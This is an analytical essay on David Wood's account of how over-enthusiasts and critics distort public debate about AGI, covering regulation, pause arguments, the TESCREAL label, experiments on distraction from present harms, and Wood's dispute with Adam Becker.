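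These successes show that regulation can work. Wood chose them because they worked, so they don't show how often regulation works, and they can't show whether a given rule about AI would work. The label "fundamentalist" fits people who would oppose a bill whatever it said, but not someone who reads the bill and opposes it as expensive and useless.

It doesn't fit More, who would hold the makers and users of AI accountable through liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance. He points out that his proposals would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He does argue, in a passage Wood quotes, that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error and so "reduces learning", and that it treats innovations as guilty until proven innocent. But he mainly objects to a central Department of AI, arguing that agencies have incentives of their own and that the industries they regulate tend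 to capture them. His classic example of harmful regulation is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Wood and More draw opposite lessons from the nuclear industry, and both could be right, since a bad regulator can stifle an industry that still needs a regulator.

Wood's best point against More is his distinction between "harm" and "ruin". He agrees that people should be free to make mistakes and learn from them when a failure would be local, but he wants much more care beforehand when it could be global. Liability has the same limit as trial and error, because after a global catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue or to pay.

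The distinction is hard to apply because the same general-purpose model might give one person bad medical advice, which is harm, and help another make a biological weapon, which could be ruin. A regulator would have to decide how much testing the model needs without knowing which will happen.

The distinction between harm and ruin also weakens Wood's own examples. Leaded petrol had been on sale for about fifty years when the United States began to phase it out, and the ozone hole already existed when governments agreed to limit CFCs. Regulators learned from the damage, which is a slow and harmful form of trial and error. So the history is good evidence that regulation can limit harm, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent ruin. Wood seems aware of this limit, because he asks for more work on the aspects of advanced AI that have no precedent.

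Bostrom makes a forceful case against one kind of AI regulation, the pause. People keep dying during a delay, so it is worthwhile only if it makes superintelligence sufficiently safer. In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is low, it is best to launch as soon as possible, or after a couple of months if safety is improving exceptionally fast. At higher risks, the best delay is usually a few years, and less than ten. It can be shorter if safety is improving very slowly, because waiting then achieves little, but if the risk is extreme and isn't falling, it is best never to launch. Bostrom often favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

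This seriously challenges Wood's call for a global pause. Supporters of a pause would have to show that the risk is high and that research during the pause would reduce it. But the case for short delays also depends on counting only people alive today. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work, which counted future generations, found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they lowered the risk to humanity's survival.

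Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating for now while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They deny that safety measures always slow development, and look for policies that reduce risk with little effect on innovation. Much of this should appeal to both Wood and More. But the plan relies on the need becoming clear in time, and Wood included the category of ruin because this may not happen.

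Wood also gives anti-regulation fundamentalists a selfish reason to reconsider. Without sensible rules, he expects worse and worse accidents, after which politicians may try to shut down the entire AGI project.

### Preoccupation

Wood illustrates preoccupation with two cartoons that spread on social media in 2020. In the first, by Graeme MacKay of the *Hamilton Spectator*, a wave labelled "COVID-19" approaches, along with advice that all will be well if people wash their hands. A larger wave labelled "Recession" follows, and then a still larger one labelled "Climate Change". The German blogger Alexander Kruel made the second by adding two more waves, bioterrorism and then artificial intelligence, the largest of all.

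Wood finds the second cartoon thought-provoking, but he warns against concluding that work on climate change or weapons of mass destruction is a distraction, on the theory that superintelligence will solve those problems anyway. He gives four reasons on Transpolitica:

1. These threats could destroy society before anyone builds AGI.
2. Even if society survives, they could cause so much political conflict that researchers develop AGI in a dysfunctional environment and get it wrong.
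3. They could kill or maim millions or even billions of people without destroying civilisation.
4. If enthusiasts seem not to care, observers will, with good reason, feel revulsion towards everyone who takes the Singularity seriously.

Only the third reason treats the victims as important in their own right. The first two should persuade even someone who cares only about a good Singularity, although the first gets weaker if AGI is forecast to arrive sooner, because society has less time to collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) extends the second reason to AI itself. It argues that the social and political harms of existing systems may worsen other threats to humanity's survival, so reducing those harms can also reduce a distant risk.

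Wood's argument that dealing with both timescales isn't exactly double the work, because the same principles apply to both, is less convincing. Even if the principles carry over, money and working hours spent on one mostly don't help with the other. A new flood barrier, for example, does nothing to make an AI safer. The cartoons don't help with dividing up effort either, because they show only how big each problem is, and a sensible budget also depends on how much difference another person or another million pounds would make.

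### Does talk of distant risk crowd out present harms?

Wood worries about enthusiasts who neglect war and the climate. Scholars who put present harms first have a related worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. A 2023 *Nature* editorial took their side: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial in order to answer it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but argues that wealthy people in the global North use them to justify investment whose burdens fall on poorer countries, and overlook actual suffering while trying to reduce future suffering.

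*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype distracts people from present harms. The first step is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. According to the paper, though, technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

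In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect ordinary readers. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines and short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious various outcomes were.

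The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose by 0.18. The main contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third study found no such effect. All the groups in the third study thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

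This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, or about people who already think of little except the Singularity, whom Wood means by "preoccupied". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments tested whether individuals are distracted, not whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. For example, a ministry with six AI specialists can't assign all of them to both present harms and the Singularity, even if its voters are concerned about both.

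## How does Wood say the shadow harms public debate, and how was the idea received?

Wood thinks the shadow does its damage in four steps:

1. Enthusiasts claim more about AGI than they know.
2. Critics notice the bad claims.
3. The critics conclude that the whole subject is unsound.
4. AGI gets much less attention than it deserves, so the world fails to prepare for it.

Wood blames both groups, and on Transpolitica he calls this a "dual problem". He uses it to explain why even AI professors and people with titles such as "Head of AI" often say things about AGI that he considers wrong or misleading.

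Failed predictions of when AGI will arrive and oversold products make AGI harder to believe in. Indifference to war and climate disasters also does damage because it makes AGI enthusiasts harder to like, and people who dislike them may stop listening without deciding whether they are right. When people use "Singularity" for five different ideas, the two sides may also be arguing about different things.

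### Is it a mistake to judge AGI by its enthusiasts?

Wood calls the critics' conclusion "a bad error of reasoning", because the case for taking AGI seriously doesn't depend on the enthusiasts' mistakes. For example, a critic who refutes the claim that Moore's Law guarantees AGI in 2045 hasn't weakened Wood's argument from the physics of the brain.

That is a good answer to anyone who can examine the arguments. Most people don't have the time, and they reasonably judge a subject partly by how reliable its supporters seem. But even they shouldn't conclude very much from exaggeration, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is a serious prospect. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that people would exaggerate about AGI if it were serious, because real technologies attract salesmen too, and a 95% chance if it were not. After hearing the exaggerations,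 she should put the chance that AGI is serious at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

Exaggeration should lower her estimate to 5% only if it were 19 times as likely about an unsound subject as about a sound one. That is hard to believe, because during the railway manias and the dot-com bubble people exaggerated wildly about technologies that did change the world. If she had reached 50% only because enthusiasts persuaded her, she should go back to her earlier view, but that is a reason to be undecided rather than to call AGI nonsense.

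Wood's explanation works least well for the professors, who can check the technical arguments themselves and so depend less than anyone on the reliability of enthusiasts. A professor who doubts that AGI is near may just have a different technical opinion.

### Fear and denial

Wood attributes denial to fear as well as bad reasoning. He draws on Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*, which argues that people build religions, philosophies and works of art partly to numb the dread of dying. Wood says people also dread humanity's extinction, or its demotion to second place behind a superintelligence, so they look for reasons to change the subject.

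On Transpolitica, Wood lists four arguments that he thinks this dread makes attractive: that AI as a whole is much weaker than its fans say; that it is a technology like any other, and people will adapt; that humanity has already survived several singularities, such as writing and the steam engine; and that somebody can always switch it off. Wood considers all four flawed, and in response to the last he doubts that anyone could switch off the entire internet. He also suspects that many critics want the mind to be more than a mechanism because such a mind might survive the death of the body. Some hold this as a religious belief, while others have given up the religion but still feel its influence.

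Wood may be right about some critics' motives, but that doesn't show that their arguments are wrong. Fear of death explains belief in AGI at least as easily as disbelief. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that transhumanism began with atheists who missed the hope that religion had offered, and who invented a secular religion that promises eternal life, with AGI as its god. Wood himself traces risk complacency to the hope of escaping death. If the same fear leads some people to believe in AGI and others to disbelieve, it isn't evidence for either view.

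The theory has one testable consequence. If critics reject AGI because they see no way to survive it, a credible plan for survival should make them more open-minded. Wood offers his own principles as a start on such a plan, but he warns against winning arguments by emotional appeal and wants the case to be rationally sound as well.

### The AGI ostriches

Wood lost patience with the critics in February 2023, during a burst of discussion about AGI risk on social media. In *Ostriches and AGI risks* (2023), a post on his blog dw2, he describes people who told him that AGI had no chance of existing, that worries about it came from Hollywood, or that everyone would be safe if nobody gave the robots legs. He found their lack of curiosity more depressing than their ignorance, since some refused to read anything he suggested. He called them "AGI ostriches". In his 2022 book, he had used the image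 of an ostrich with its head in the sand for an enthusiast who played down the risks.

But Wood's advice in the post is for his own side. He tells people who warn about AGI to stop tolerating the shadow. They ally themselves too easily with over-enthusiasts, he says, because both groups believe that AGI is possible, may come soon and would transform human life. He also wants them to:

- retire stock examples such as the AI that destroys the world to make paperclips, and start from dangers that people already worry about, such as autonomous weapons and runaway malware;
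- explain how people could manage the risks, with examples of past successes such as the reduction of acid rain and the nuclear agreements between Reagan and Gorbachev;
- divide the problem of AGI safety into smaller projects, with a separate team for each.

The ostriches' remarks give the shadow theory little support. Someone who thinks a robot without legs is harmless is unlikely to think so because of an overconfident forecast for 2045. One ostrich said that anything an AGI did would be the will of the universe, which sounds more like an extreme enthusiast than a critic who had heard too much hype. And the three pieces of advice in the list would be sensible even if no enthusiast had ever exaggerated.

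### TESCREAL

In 2023 Wood also found himself on the receiving end of a label. Torres had coined "TESCREAL" while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It stands for seven movements or ideas:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, the form that organised transhumanism took in the late 1980s and early 1990s;
- singularitarianism;
- cosmism, which looks forward to people merging with technology and leaving biology behind;
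- rationalism, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to improve people's reasoning;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

Torres argues on Truthdig that companies are racing to build AGI partly for profit and partly because of a vision of "posthumans" spreading through space in enormous numbers, which superintelligent AGI would be the most direct way to achieve. Torres treats the seven ideologies as a single bundle because each grew out of earlier ones and the same people helped shape several of them. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the finished paper also traces the ethical ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to eugenics.

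Torres thinks the bundle is dangerous because the future it imagines is so large. Bostrom has suggested that there could be 10⁵⁸ digital people, and the 1.3 billion people now in poverty hardly count compared with that number. Someone who takes the comparison seriously could justify almost any sacrifice today. Torres gives the example of Yudkowsky, who endorsed military strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres also objects to accelerationists, who share the utopian vision and want to achieve it as fast as possible with little or no regulation.

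Wood replied in "Against Contractionism" in Mindplex Magazine. He compared using the label to saying that all Christians deny evolution because some do, and he cited his two shadows to make the same point. He is a transhumanist but not a longtermist, and by "catastrophe" he means anything that kills large numbers of living people. Longtermists point out that killing everyone would end humanity's future, while killing 90% would not. Wood accepts that this may be correct in theory but denies that it justifies neglecting people today.

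He then offered his own list, CASHAP: contractionism (lumping different people and ideas together), accelerationism, successionism (welcoming the replacement of humanity by AI, regardless of what happens to humans), hype, and anti-politics. Much of the list repeats the attitudes in the shadow under new names. Wood and Torres evidently dislike many of the same attitudes and disagree mainly about how many people to blame for them.

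Torres is inconsistent about who counts as a TESCREAList. Near the start of the Truthdig essay, Torres defines one as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. The second definition certainly includes Wood, and the first may too, since he thinks that parts of every ideology in the bundle except longtermism deserve wide support. But Torres also says in the essay that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views. In an interview with the writer R.U. Sirius (2023, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*), Torres agreed that transhumanists vary a great deal, and explained that the term was meant to point to the worst aspects of these movements, which had become the most influential. Wood's comparison with crude stereotypes is therefore partly unfair.

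Brennan makes a more careful version of his objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to continue at full speed, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will help determine the whole future. Brennan thinks the label is useful for showing outsiders these shared assumptions, but that Torres misuses it by acting as if everyone who believes one of the seven ideas believes the rest.

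Torres ought to be an ideal example of Wood's over-critic, but doesn't fit the four steps well. Torres told Sirius that there was no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to AGI, and that climate change might wreck the society that would have to build it. Neither reason depends on the faults of enthusiasts, and the one about climate is among Wood's own reasons for distrusting precise dates. (Later progress has made the doubt about language models look much weaker.)

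Torres also doesn't want people to ignore the subject. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which goes further than the pause Wood wants. Torres was still making the case in Jacobin (2025), arguing that many technology leaders imagine digital posthumans replacing humanity and regard this as progress. Wood also condemns that view, which he would call successionism.

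### The dispute with Adam Becker

Wood used the shadow most angrily against the science journalist Adam Becker (not the Becker who wrote *The Denial of Death*). Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks the futures that Silicon Valley's billionaires promise. Hendrix (2025) interviewed him when it came out, in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*. Becker said that these men have found an ideology, almost a religious faith, that convinces them that what is good for them is good for humanity. He called AGI "ill-defined" and said no science supported their claims about AI. On the podcast Keen On America, he acknowledged that language models have some value, but he regards fears of superintelligence as science fiction.

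Becker's best example is climate change. He told Hendrix that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to build a superintelligence and then ask it for three things that would solve the problem, which Becker compared to making three wishes. Becker thinks the main obstacle is political persuasion, because most of the necessary technology already exists. A superintelligence could therefore solve the problem only by taking over the world.

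Wood responded in July 2025 with *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, another post on dw2. He gave "three cheers" to part of Becker's book, agreeing that technology leaders overestimate their abilities outside their own fields, are naive about colonising other planets, and disregard their critics. But he accused Becker of attacking strawmen, including the ideas that superintelligence requires a detailed copy of the human brain and that it depends on smooth exponential progress.

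Wood's technical argument is stronger. Researchers have made AI far more capable by training large networks, without first understanding the brain. Slower progress in computer chips also need not stop AI, provided that other improvements bring it to the point where it helps design its successors. Becker is persuasive on climate, and Wood has little reason to object, because he too criticises people who leave such problems for a superintelligence to solve. However, the fact that a superintelligence wouldn't fix the climate is not evidence that nobody can build one.

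Wood says that Becker sets aside Bostrom's views on superintelligence because of Bostrom's statements about race, and Elon Musk's because Musk is naive about Mars. If that describes the book fairly, Becker makes the mistake that Wood's shadow theory describes, which Wood has complained about since 2021. But most of Wood's other objections concern brains, computer chips and the nature of intelligence, and Becker's doubts about those don't depend on the character of AGI enthusiasts.

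Wood also calls Becker an "AGI denier", comparing him to people who think uncertainty about global warming is a reason to wait. Not knowing where a climate tipping point lies is a reason to cut emissions sooner, and Wood thinks uncertainty about AGI should make people act sooner too. This is a strong reply to people who conclude from the uncertainty that there is plenty of time, but a much weaker one to people who think AGI has almost no chance of arriving. Scientists can also measure the warming so far, whereas the case for an AI catastrophe relies more on argument.

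Wood asked himself whether he should be grateful for the criticism and answered "yes, but". Almost nothing in Becker's book was new to him, he wrote, because he had been giving talks about the shadow since 2021. He admitted, though, that similar confusions still often dominated the public conversation and that he needed to "up my game". His post may not have helped, because he asks for constructive engagement while accusing Becker of chicanery and many of Becker's readers of a psychological hunger to scorn the rich.

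Five months later, in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on dw2, Wood argued that the few people who will own near-AGI systems deserve as much attention as the danger of uncontrollable AI. This brings him closer to Becker, who told Hendrix that entrenched economic powers usually don't produce the best answers to big questions. However, Wood attributes the danger to incentives and says oligarchs needn't be particularly bad people.

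### Chace and Danaylov

People who were friendlier to Wood said more about his remedies than about the shadow. Calum Chace, his co-host on the London Futurists podcast, said in their episode on *The Singularity Principles* that he was partly unconvinced. Wood hoped that humanity could settle its moral disagreements in time to build a beneficial AGI, but Chace thought this was impossible, since Americans couldn't even agree that a coup against their own democracy was bad. Wood cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as proof that people can agree on general principles, and Chace replied that it is very broad and that governments often ignore it. Wood suggested starting with narrower questions, such as facial recognition and autonomous weapons.

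Chace preferred to hope that people could merge with superintelligent machines, and he thought it not unreasonable to hope that wisdom increases with intelligence. The second hope is close to the belief in automatic "superethics" that Wood includes in the shadow, although Chace did not present it as a certainty.

The podcaster Nikola Danaylov was more enthusiastic. In *David Wood on the Singularity Principles*, Danaylov (2022) praised the book as a "unique, comprehensive, and principled framework". He listed more than a dozen topics from their two-hour conversation, including Wood's definition of the Singularity and the story of Columbus, but not the shadow. Danaylov, who also writes as Socrates, later interviewed Adam Becker. In *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, Socrates (2025) called Becker's book "sharp, timely, and necessary", less than four weeks before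 Wood called it dangerous. Interviewers tend to be generous to their guests, but the two verdicts are compatible, since someone can admire Wood's plan for managing AI and also think, as Wood does, that the billionaires need a reality check.

### Is AGI still neglected?

In the preface to his 2022 book, Wood complained that the Singularity received "nothing like the attention it deserves" and that people sniggered and rolled their eyes at it. He later wrote in Mindplex Magazine that people had become much less likely to dismiss superintelligence outright.

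If he is right, many people changed their minds even though enthusiasts kept exaggerating. That wouldn't refute his theory, since people might have changed their minds sooner without the shadow. AI also became far more capable after 2022, and using it probably changed more minds than any argument did. Someone who no longer dismisses superintelligence may still know very little about it, or ignore the benefits that Wood also wants people to consider.

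A proper test of Wood's theory would give two groups the same sound case for AGI, add an obvious exaggeration for one group, and compare how seriously each group took the sound part. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments came fairly close, and the extra worry they found counts against the idea that dramatic claims usually lead to dismissal. But the experiments didn't test how people react when they catch someone exaggerating, which is the situation Wood describes.
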